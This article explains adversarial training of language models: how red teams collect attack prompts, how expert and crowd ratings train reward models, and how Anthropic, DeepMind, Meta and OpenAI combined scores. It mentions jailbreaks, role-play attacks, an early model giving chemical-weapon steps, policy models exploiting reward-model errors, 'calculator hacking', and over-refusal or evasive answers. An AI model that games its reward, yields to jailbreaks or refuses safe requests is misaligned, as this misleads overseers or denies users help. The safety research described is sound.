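# Adversarial Training of Language Models on Red-Team Prompts and Expert-Rated Responses

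## The method in outline and the problem it addresses

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more dependable by training it on inputs that make it fail. For a language model, these inputs are *adversarial prompts*, which are requests likely to produce a response the developer does not want. A *red team* of people or other models writes the prompts, and people rate the language model's responses. When judging a response takes specialist knowledge, as with a question about drug doses, the raters may be *domain experts* such as clinicians or chemists. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from the ratings to score new responses. The developer then trains the language model, called the *policy model* during training, to earn higher scores.

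By the end of 2023, Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had all published versions of the method, which was meant to reduce dangerous answers. A known side effect is that the model avoids questions it could have answered safely.

### Why ordinary training leaves rare failures

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text, usually one from the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this goal differs from following someone's instructions helpfully and safely. The web contains plenty of abuse and bad advice, and a model that learns to imitate it picks those up too.

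The usual correction is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score for it, and shifts towards outputs that score higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. The developer first trains a model that can follow a user's questions, then collects people's preferences between responses and fits a reward model to them. Finally, the model being trained, called the policy model, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy model towards higher scores. Researchers first developed the technique on simulated robots and Atari games. ChatGPT made it famous, and it is now one stage in a longer sequence called post-training.

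RLHF teaches a model to respond to the kinds of prompts used in training, and dangerous requests are scarce among everyday prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's InstructGPT mainly on prompts submitted by its customers. In the reward model's dataset, 45.6% of these prompts asked for generated text, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were requests to brainstorm. With that mix, raters presumably seldom compare two responses to a dangerous request, so the reward model has little training data for judging such responses. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that models they had trained for helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models also trained on red-team data.

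Testing a model on typical conversations will not reliably reveal the rare failures that remain after ordinary training. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations. A developer who checks 1,000 typical conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing one, but a service that handles ten million conversations a day will produce about a hundred daily. More generally, if query *i* has probability p(i) of drawing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − p(i)), which climbs towards certainty as queries accumulate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the aggregate risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They note that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They also found that a model can refuse a particular query nearly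 every time but occasionally comply if someone keeps asking.

Measurements from real use suggest that rates this low are normal. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. One kind of cheating, which they call calculator hacking, occurred about 35 times per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. A test on 1,000 such conversations would have had about a 70% chance of missing it. High-stakes situations can be similarly rare. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking.

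Waiting for failures to occur in ordinary use is slow, and users encounter them first. Developers therefore search for them with adversarial prompts. A good adversarial prompt can reveal in one attempt a failure that might take a hundred thousand ordinary conversations to appear.

Adversarial prompts are not representative of everyday use. The *violation rate*, meaning the share of responses or conversations in which the model breaks the rule under test, may be 10% on adversarial prompts and tiny in everyday use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) therefore treats red teaming, which tries to elicit or amplify a behaviour, separately from methods that estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of forbidden content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Tests on prompts that had caused earlier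 models to fail predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance, while regenerating responses to a plain sample of real traffic predicted it 92% of the time. This is a serious weakness in using adversarial prompts to measure everyday risk, but it matters much less for training, where a prompt is useful because the model fails on it.

### One turn of the loop

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) defines red teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. The update distinguishes adversarial training from a safety test.

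A round begins when a red-team member writes a prompt or holds a short conversation to try to get a bad response. The policy model then produces more than one response, and these can differ a good deal because its outputs are partly random. At Anthropic, where the red team consisted of crowdworkers, the interface showed two responses at each turn. This gave two chances to catch a failure and gave the rater a pair to compare.

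The rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Anthropic asked raters to pick the more harmful response, while Meta, for its Llama 2 models, asked for the safer one. Both approaches produce a record of which response is better for that prompt.

Thousands of such records train the reward model. It is typically a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score r. The standard link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

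P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, the exponent is −1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / 1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Lambert stresses that only the difference between the scores matters. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

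Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns the raters' choices the highest possible probability. For each pair of responses, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the one the rater preferred. The penalty is about 0.31 if the model scored that response 1 point above the other, and about 1.31 if 1 point below. Confident mistakes receive the largest penalties, so they account for most of the correction.

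Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy model receives prompts, adversarial ones among them, and writes responses. The reward model scores these, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No person rates these new responses, which is why a limited stock of human judgements can steer a very large amount of training. It is also a weakness, since the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters and the policy model can learn to exploit its errors. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point:

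total reward = r − λ × D

Here D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy model's output probabilities have moved from their original values, and λ sets how heavily to penalize that movement. The penalty's importance varies; Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001 and suspected the penalty was unnecessary.

Then the red team attacks the improved model. Prompts that worked last time may no longer work, so the team needs new ones, and the reward model needs updating too. Meta found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy model starts writing responses unlike those in the ratings. The company collected new comparisons in weekly batches, using responses from the latest version of Llama 2-Chat. DeepMind ran a similar cycle for its dialogue agent Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). People probed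 the agent, and DeepMind trained reward models on their judgements, then used the improved agent to collect more data. Bai and colleagues also updated their models roughly weekly in the last phase of their work, but the 22,000 comparisons from that phase were all about helpfulness and included no red-team data.

### Dangerous, evasive and useful answers

Take a mild household question. Someone with mould in the shower asks whether bleach and vinegar together would make a stronger cleaner.

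The model might answer yes and suggest proportions, which is dangerous because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Or it might reply that household chemicals can be hazardous, that every situation is different, and that a professional could advise. That reply is neither harmful nor false in itself, but the person learns nothing about the gas and may go ahead. A safe and useful answer is no, with the reason and advice to use one product alone, rinse it off and keep a window open.

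A *dangerous response* gives information, advice or encouragement likely to harm the user or someone else. An *evasive response* avoids harm by deflecting or hedging, but gives the user little or nothing useful. *Over-refusal* means refusing a request that the model could safely have answered, for example by saying "I can't discuss mixing chemicals." The categories overlap, though a model can be evasive without refusing.

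A rater cannot sort responses into these categories without looking at the prompt. To test misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries designed to extract instructions for making chlorine gas, and they counted the statement that bleach and vinegar produce it as harmful output. In a reply to the person with the mouldy shower, the same statement is the warning. Training with a reward model that penalizes any mention of the reaction would fix the response to the misuse query but make the reply about the shower worse.

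Training can easily push a model towards evasion. Ganguli and colleagues observe that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help. Many of the early models trained by Bai and colleagues gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who had expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a flat refusal is probably enough to score very well on red-team prompts, and that refusing is far easier to learn than being helpful. If raters never choose a better answer over a refusal, training will not push the model towards better answers.

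### Where the method came from

Researchers were attacking systems to collect training data before today's chatbots existed. In an earlier project called "build it, break it, fix it", crowdworkers wrote offensive messages that a text classifier misclassified as harmless, and the researchers retrained the classifier on them. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, applied this approach to chatbots. They asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to provoke unsafe replies, and gathered 5,784 conversations, known as the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. Workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels.

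Xu and colleagues used the data to train a classifier that could screen a bot's replies, and in separate experiments they rewrote training examples so that the bot itself would learn safer replies. They did not use reinforcement learning. They had already seen the trade-off between safety and engagement that the field still faces, in which a bot that answers every message with "I don't know how to respond" never offends anyone but is one that nobody would want to talk to.

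By the start of 2022, red-teaming had taken a settled form, as in Google's instructions for *LaMDA* (2022), a dialogue model. Crowdworkers had to try to provoke an unsafe response at every exchange, mark any such response with a thumbs-down, and stop after ten exchanges if nothing had worked. Google used the labels for supervised training, in which a model learns from labelled examples. In March, OpenAI's InstructGPT used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) but had no separate training for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues combined red-teaming with RLHF in April, using about 44,000 red-team comparisons to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Ganguli and colleagues later released 38,961 of Anthropic's red-team attacks for others to study. For Sparrow, in September, DeepMind split "good dialogue" into written rules and had raters judge each rule separately, which made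 the ratings more specific than a general verdict of harmful or harmless.

In 2023, OpenAI and Meta used the method in much larger releases. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk attack the model, and used some of what they found as training data. OpenAI also added a language model that graded responses against a written rubric. Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2-Chat, one for helpfulness and a *safety reward model* that scored only how safe a response was, because a single model had trouble learning both.

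### What a result has to report

A claim that a model gives fewer dangerous answers means little unless the baseline is stated. Ganguli and colleagues compared their RLHF models with a plain language model, a model given only a prompt asking it to behave well, and a model that picked its least harmful responses out of sixteen attempts. An improvement over the plain model might come from any part of the training. To attribute it to the adversarial prompts, one would want to compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on those prompts, and developers rarely release such pairs. Baselines can also vary within a single announcement. For its 2025 work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o when clinicians judged the responses, and with the previous GPT-5 when an automated grader did.

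It also matters who judges the responses. Crowdworkers can recognise an insult but may not recognise a wrong drug dose. An automated grader is cheap and consistent, but it can miss the same problems as the model it grades. When Meta varied the amount of safety data in Llama 2-Chat's training, it scored the results with its own safety reward model, and the training itself raises that kind of score. Ratings from people who had no part in the training would be stronger evidence, and tests using attacks from a red team whose work was not used in training would be stronger still.

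Any loss of helpfulness has to be measured on the same models as safety, or a model that refuses everything will score best. In Anthropic's comparison, the model that chose its response from sixteen attempts was the hardest to attack at every size, but Ganguli and colleagues report that it tended to achieve this by being evasive.

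## How adversarial prompts are collected

Adversarial training mostly corrects failures that someone has already found, so the people who write the adversarial prompts, and the instructions they follow, strongly influence which dangers it addresses. In 2022 and 2023, the leading developers collected prompts in quite different ways. Anthropic let its attackers choose their own subjects, while DeepMind gave each attacker a single rule to make the model break. Meta planned its prompts by subject and style of attack, and OpenAI took most of its prompts from real users.

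### Open-ended attacks by crowdworkers

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Each worker first wrote a short description of the planned attack, then talked to the model and tried to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The researchers gave workers a few example topics, asked them to be creative and keep to one topic per conversation, and discouraged obvious profanity. Workers could otherwise do as they liked, and because Anthropic did not define "harmful", each worker decided what counted.

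Most conversations ran for one to four exchanges. After each exchange, the worker picked the more harmful of two responses, which gives the reward model examples of what to avoid but few examples of good answers. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic assigned workers to its models at random and did not tell them which one they had. Of the 38,961 attacks, 17,739 were on its largest model, far more than on any other. This model's only safeguard was a prompt asking it to behave well. The comparisons from these conversations became the reward model's training data.

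About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, who averaged more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. Pay probably contributed, since workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, however long these took, and so earned more per hour by working quickly. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another and changing the first letter each time. A reward model learns little more from a hundred such conversations than from the first few. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the most prolific or skilful attackers had distorted their comparison of the models. The main results held, though this doesn't address the lack of variety in the prompts.

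The collection of nearly 39,000 attacks has obvious gaps. Reviewers labelled a random sample of 1,000 by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent misconduct such as lying, while self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were among the rarer ones. The researchers saw no attacks involving computer code, although the models' training data included code. They also informally attacked the models and found a successful type of attack, based on role play, that was missing from the released data.

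### One rule at a time

For Sparrow, DeepMind wrote 23 rules, each short enough to understand on its own, such as "Do not offer financial advice." The starting model seldom produced harmful language unless provoked, so the researchers based the rules about harm on published research instead of waiting for failures. Each participant saw one rule, held a conversation meant to make the model break it, and then judged whether the model had done so. The researchers collected 14,576 of these conversations.

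*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* tested whether it helps to give people a narrow target by comparing two groups of conversations with the same underlying model. In 538 conversations, participants tried to make the model break one specific rule. In another 540, they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed in their instructions as examples. Other raters then judged every conversation against every rule, with two people judging each combination.

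Participants who had a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break that rule than participants who had the general rule. The difference was especially large for rules such as the one on financial advice, which participants attacking the general rule seldom thought of even though it was on their list.

The comparison shows that a developer can direct attackers to a subject on which it lacks data, and that merely mentioning the subject in a list is much less effective. Such direction could fill gaps like Anthropic's lack of attacks on code. However, people can be expected to attack a subject more often when told to, and the comparison does not establish that specific rules uncover more harm in total.

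At least 19 of the conversations that targeted the general rule revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. The paper gives the total number of these conversations as 540 in one passage and 566 in another, but the share is between 3% and 4% either way. This share is small, but DeepMind would not have found these failures by testing only its specific rules.

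DeepMind also tested whether specific rules make better use of the data. It trained two classifiers on 70% of the 538 rule-specific conversations and had them predict, for the rest, whether the model had broken any rule. One classifier read the conversation together with the text of a rule and judged the rules one by one. The other gave a single overall verdict. The researchers scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen acceptable conversation:

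| Classifier | AUC with all the training data | AUC with half the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each rule separately | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gives one overall verdict | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The rule-by-rule classifier did better with half the data than the other classifier did with all of it. Needing less data is useful because every extra conversation may upset someone. However, the test set held only about 160 conversations, and the classifiers also differed in how they produced their answers, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement. Raters also agreed more often about specific rules than about harm in general.

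### Planned prompts, user traffic and harmless near-copies

Meta's instructions for Llama 2 classified prompts by risk category and attack vector. The risk category was the subject, which could be criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, or unqualified advice on matters such as medicine and money. The attack vector was the style of the request, such as psychological manipulation, false premises, misspelling, metaphor, role play or a language other than English. Developers can check which combinations of subject and style nobody has tried. They can't use this method to find subjects or styles that its designers never thought of, so open-ended attacks are more useful for that.

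Annotators wrote prompts to fit this scheme and picked the safest of several responses according to written guidelines. Early on, Meta also asked them to write safe answers. Meta stopped after a few thousand answers because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

Meta ran separate red-team exercises with more than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. Participants saw definitions of the risks and only a handful of examples, then joined a small team working on one risk or one style of attack. They labelled each conversation by type of risk and rated its severity on a five-point scale. Several reported that early versions of the model gave unsafe answers when a request was framed as creative writing or worded in positive, uplifting language. Meta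 used data from these exercises in further training. Participants could write in other languages, but all the exercises aimed at answers in English, so they provide little evidence of how the model behaves when it answers in another language, such as Arabic.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), most of the prompts OpenAI used to train GPT-4 on refusals were requests from real users in production, collected with their consent. Automated classifiers, GPT-4 itself and human reviewers sorted these by type of content. OpenAI then added prompts from red teamers, models and existing datasets. It also had labellers try to get around the intended behaviour and rank the responses they received. OpenAI reports that this made the model more robust but did not eliminate *jailbreaks*, which are prompts built to defeat a model's safety training.

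Real traffic contains wording that a paid attacker might never think of. But it contains few dangerous requests, and a system that sorts the traffic presumably misses kinds of harm it has no category for. Red teamers' prompts can fill some of these gaps.

Because a model can score well on harmful requests simply by refusing, OpenAI also used *boundary prompts*. It had its models rewrite harmful requests to ask for nothing forbidden while staying as similar as possible to the originals. For instance, a request for a way to poison a neighbour's dog might become a question about how to tell whether a dog has eaten poison. A rule-based reward model, a language model that grades responses against a written rubric, then checked that GPT-4 was not refusing the harmless version. Since the two prompts use nearly the same words, the model has to respond to what the person wants in order to get a high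 reward on both. The method depends on careful rewriting, because the model is rewarded for answering a rewritten request even if it is still harmful.

### Recruiting and briefing outside experts

OpenAI began recruiting experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022. It looked for people with research or professional experience in cybersecurity, biological risk, chemistry, nuclear risk, economics, law, education and healthcare. The experts worked in rounds, starting from a guess about where the greatest risks lay and adjusting it as results came in. One expert asked an early version of GPT-4 how to make a dangerous chemical at home. The model supplied the steps, and OpenAI collected more data to teach it to refuse such requests.

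OpenAI has since described a more formal procedure in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Its staff first work out what might go wrong, who would be harmed, and who or what would cause the harm. They then choose subjects to test and recruit outside experts to match, considering their professions, where they live and which languages they speak. The experts can broaden or refine the list of subjects once they start.

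OpenAI then has to decide which version of the model the experts will attack. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of while there is still time to influence training. But that version is harder to use, and many of its failures may be gone by release. Testing a nearly finished version shows which gaps remain, but leaves less time to close them.

Experts receive descriptions of the model, its known limits, and any existing safeguards, along with instructions for the testing interface and a list of the most important risks. OpenAI lets them explore freely when it is looking for unfamiliar risks. For more structured testing, it may specify the subject and the kind of attacker to imitate. Some experts send many prompts quickly through a programming interface, while others use the ordinary product or a special platform that shows several responses side by side.

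For each finding, the expert typically records the prompt, the response, the category of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. The reasons are a useful addition to what Anthropic gathered from its crowdworkers, because an engineer reading a conversation about laboratory technique may not know why a chemist found one sentence alarming. Staff then decide whether the response breaks an existing policy or the policy needs to change.

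An expert's prompt is not necessarily used in training. Ahmad and colleagues mostly describe the prompts as a basis for automated tests that OpenAI can rerun on later models. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives both testing and safer training as reasons for finding a model's mistakes.

OpenAI's terms for red teamers suit people with other jobs. When it called for members of its Red Teaming Network, OpenAI promised payment and required no experience with AI, but warned that projects might stay confidential indefinitely. On the network's question-and-answer page, it says that even five hours a year would be valuable, and that it selects members for each project by fit and looks for new perspectives in later projects. Applications have since closed. Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to examine the prompts, although OpenAI publishes many of the findings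 in *system cards*, the documents that describe how it tested a model.

By 2024 the campaigns were much larger. For GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages. Testing had four phases. Ten red teamers tried an early version of the model in the first, and the last used the ordinary iPhone app. The testers found the model unintentionally imitating the user's voice in its answers, a failure few people would have anticipated.

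OpenAI's documents from 2026 suggest that it now concentrates experts on the most dangerous subjects. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology, plus feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts, external testers, and more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, it assembled difficult test requests from production traffic and human red-teaming, two of the sources it had used to train GPT-4. According to the model's system card, OpenAI also reran jailbreaks found in earlier rounds to make sure they no longer worked.

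Specialists can contribute before anyone writes a prompt. OpenAI has advertised for a biosafety red-teaming specialist to shape the questions, scenarios and success criteria, check the quality of reports, and find outside experts where needed. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022, by contrast, had to settle nearly all of this themselves.

### What attackers know and where they come from

Some of those crowdworkers asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues said they did not know whether the workers could judge the answers. Someone without training in chemistry might count a confident but wrong answer as a successful attack, or miss one that would help, and the reward model would then be trained on that mistaken rating. The researchers suggested bringing in specialist organisations or letting workers flag attacks that need expert judgement. Ahmad and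 colleagues point out that as models improve, people need more knowledge to tell how dangerous an answer is, which makes the problem worse.

The attackers have also come from a narrow range of backgrounds. Of Anthropic's 324 workers, 115 answered a survey about their background. Only one identified as Hispanic, none was under 25, and about two-thirds had a degree, twice the share in the American population. DeepMind accepted only native English speakers in Britain who had at least an undergraduate degree. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that its experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced how they probed the model's politics and values. It adds that OpenAI's way of recruiting them favours risks that already concern academics and AI companies.

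People from such similar backgrounds could easily miss an insult that works only in another language, or a scam aimed at migrants. Anthropic's survey was anonymous, so Anthropic could not test whether people from different backgrounds wrote different attacks. The wider mix of languages and countries among GPT-4o's red teamers was a sensible response to a likely problem, but nobody had measured its size.

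### Sparing the people who do the work

Writing and reading harmful conversations can be distressing, so developers limit how much of this work people have to do. DeepMind set strict limits on work involving sensitive rules and raised them only if participants reported no effect on their well-being. Participants could also skip a rule or task without penalty. As a result, DeepMind trained its reward model on 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming to have feelings, but only 517 for the rule against threats and 284 for the rule against sexual aggression.

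This restraint may have made the training less effective. Training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice, and DeepMind suggests that the smaller amount of data was one reason. The rating counts only partly fit this explanation. The medical rule had 1,168 ratings, more than the 734 for the rule on conspiracy theories, where training did help. The rule on sexual aggression had the fewest ratings of all, but it is not among the five failures. DeepMind's other explanation is that Sparrow could search the web and often found pages that appeared to support an answer it should not have given. This seems more convincing for medical advice.

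Anthropic told its attackers to stay within their own tolerance for risk and to avoid any subject they found upsetting, which may help explain why self-harm and child abuse appeared so rarely in the data. It took more care with the people who reviewed finished attacks, because they had to read conversations that others had written. It recruited reviewers only from Upwork, where it could pay them by the hour and keep in touch with them daily, and it let them preview a conversation and skip it.

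Surveys found little distress. In 12 of 533 responses (2.3%), DeepMind's attackers reported that the work affected their well-being worse than similar work without harmful language. Of the 209 people who rated finished conversations, 13 (6.2%) reported the same. The gap makes sense because attackers could turn down a rule before starting, whereas raters had to read a conversation before deciding to skip it. At Anthropic, reviewers rated how "upset" they felt at an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, though only 15 people answered. These surveys probably understate the harm somewhat, since anyone who found the work unbearable likely left. One DeepMind participant said that just being asked to think about a subject could be upsetting.

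Models can also write adversarial prompts, which spares people some of this work and costs less. Anthropic's crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 an attack. DeepMind used model-written questions in Sparrow's training because human attacks were expensive to collect. However, automated attackers have had trouble producing variety. OpenAI observed in 2024 that they often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that did not work.

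## How ratings become additional reward models

Raters can choose the better of two responses or judge a single response by itself. Choices show the reward model which response is better, but the better response may still be dangerous. Judging a single response can identify that problem, for instance by recording that the response breaks the rule against medical advice. In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic and Meta built their reward models mainly on choices, while DeepMind and OpenAI added scorers that evaluate each response by itself. A developer with several scorers then has to combine their outputs into a single reward.

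### Learning from comparisons

Anthropic had the simplest design, a single reward model, which it called a preference model. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful and honest response when they asked for ordinary help, and the more harmful one in red-team conversations, where they attacked the language model. Reversing the red-team choices gives all the comparisons the same form, a prompt with a better and a worse response, so one reward model can train on them together.

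Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments on about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-team comparisons. Crowdworkers could mark how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, so a modest difference in rudeness could count as much as the difference between refusing to plan a bank robbery and planning one.

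The largest version of the preference model had 52 billion parameters. It was trained first on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then for one pass on the crowdworkers' comparisons. It takes the whole conversation as input but scores only the last response.

Anthropic needed both kinds of comparison, since a preference model trained on one kind does much worse than chance on the other. However, mixing them builds a fixed balance between helpfulness and harmlessness into the preference model. To change that balance, a developer has to retrain the preference model on a different mix or change which prompts the policy model sees during reinforcement learning. Anthropic increased the share of ordinary requests when its policy models became too cautious, and reported that this only partly solved the problem.

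*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes the comparisons used to train Meta's separate helpfulness and safety reward models. Raters followed different guidelines for each and graded every preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better/unsure". In the safety comparisons, they also recorded whether each response was safe. Only the preferred response was safe in 18% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. For that 35%, the preference alone would not show that the preferred response was unsafe. Meta excluded pairs in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would also find the safer response better. This makes the data more consistent, but it may remove cases in which the safe response was useless.

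Meta also made use of the strength of each preference. It subtracted a margin, m, from the difference in scores before calculating the penalty:

penalty = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, the same as for a tie with no margin. The reward model can reduce this penalty only by moving the scores further apart. Meta set larger margins for stronger preferences and found that this made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses differed clearly.

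Meta trained the safety reward model on its safety comparisons and Anthropic's red-team data, with helpfulness comparisons making up a tenth of the mixture. That tenth was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe and so differed little in danger. Meta then tested both reward models on safety comparisons held out from training, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Strength of the rater's preference | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
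|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Better | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| All safety comparisons | 64.5% | 62.8% |

Much of the error behind the low overall accuracy of 64.5% comes from pairs that the raters themselves could hardly separate. The safety model did well on pairs with clear differences, which matter more for avoiding dangerous answers. However, its lead over the helpfulness model was modest, and it trailed on helpfulness comparisons, at 56.2% to 63.2%.

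These figures show that the two models specialised, but not that two models work better than one, because neither was meant to do both jobs and the helpfulness model had also trained on some safety data. Meta's case for the split rests more on the argument that a single model would have to recognise which prompts are adversarial as well as rank the responses.

### Learning from verdicts

DeepMind's raters judged whether Sparrow had broken a specific rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". DeepMind discarded the "unsure" ratings and reduced the rest to two labels, break or follow. The rule model trained on these labels takes as input a conversation and then a question that quotes the rule in full and asks whether Sparrow followed it. The model learns to answer yes or no, and its score is the probability it assigns to "yes".

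DeepMind built the rule model from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter language model that also underlies Sparrow. The input includes the text of the rule, so one model can check conversations against all 23 rules, and what it learns about insults may help it recognise threats. That would help because violations were scarce. Only 9% of the 517 ratings for the rule against threats recorded a violation, which leaves fewer than 50 examples of threats. Placing the rule after the conversation also saves computation, because the model can process the conversation once and reuse the result for every rule.

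DeepMind trained separate preference models to measure whether a response is useful, which the rule model does not do. It trained them on raters' choices among two to five responses. It also added a response from an unrelated conversation to each comparison, which taught the preference models to give low scores to off-topic replies. Many of the raters had never done the rule task. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* suggests that they may have picked rule-breaking responses without realising it, in which case a preference model would reward some responses that the rule model penalised.

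OpenAI's grader for GPT-4 needs no ratings of individual responses at all. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes a rule-based reward model that is simply GPT-4 with written instructions. It receives the policy model's response, a rubric written by people and, optionally, the prompt. In one example, the rubric has four possible grades:

- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive one
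- a response containing disallowed content
- a safe response that does not refuse

Whether a grade earns a reward can depend on the prompt. OpenAI rewards the model for refusing a harmful request and for not refusing a prompt that OpenAI knows is safe.

So people write rubrics and check how prompts are sorted instead of judging responses. If a harmless question is sorted among the harmful ones, training will reward the model for refusing it. But a change of policy requires only a new rubric, whereas Anthropic or Meta would have to collect new comparisons.

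A full rubric can be much more detailed than the four-way example. OpenAI published one with 18 options, lettered A to R. It separates refusals that give reasons from those that do not, and content that promotes extremism from content that merely describes something harmful in context. The grader gives its letter before explaining it, which makes the letter easy for a program to read. But a language model writes from left to right, so the explanation comes too late to improve the choice. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes later OpenAI graders whose rules are built from short statements about a response, such as that it is judgmental.

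### Merging the scores during training

Sparrow's preference scores and rule scores are on different scales. A rule score is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, while a preference score can be any number. If DeepMind simply added them, the preference score could easily swamp the rules. It therefore normalised each score first, by subtracting the recent average and dividing by the recent standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The reward for a response was then:

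reward = normalised preference scores + average of the normalised rule scores − penalties for length and bad formatting

Suppose preference scores have averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and rule scores have averaged 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A response that people would like gets a preference score of 3 but a rule score of only 0.8. Its normalised scores are +1 and −2, for a total of −1, so training discourages it. Without normalisation, the total would be 3.8, well above the average of 1.9, and training would encourage it.

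Even after normalising, a sum lets a popular response make up for a broken rule. Meta's method for Llama 2 prevents this in some cases by using only one score at a time:

- If the prompt carries a tag marking it as likely to draw out an unsafe response, the reward is the safety score.
- If the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is again the safety score, whatever the prompt.
- Otherwise the reward is the helpfulness score.

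These scores run from 0 to 1. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1, but it would get 0.9 if its safety score were 0.2. Meta then rescales and normalises the reward and subtracts the usual penalty for diverging from the original model.

Touvron and colleagues report that at the 0.15 threshold the safety model had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set, meaning that 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses. The low threshold avoids penalizing harmless answers by mistake, but it lets many unsafe ones through to be scored on helpfulness. The tags are the main protection against this, so it is important to tag the right prompts. On a tagged prompt, however, helpfulness doesn't count toward the reward, so a curt refusal does as well as a careful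 explanation unless the safety model scores the explanation higher.

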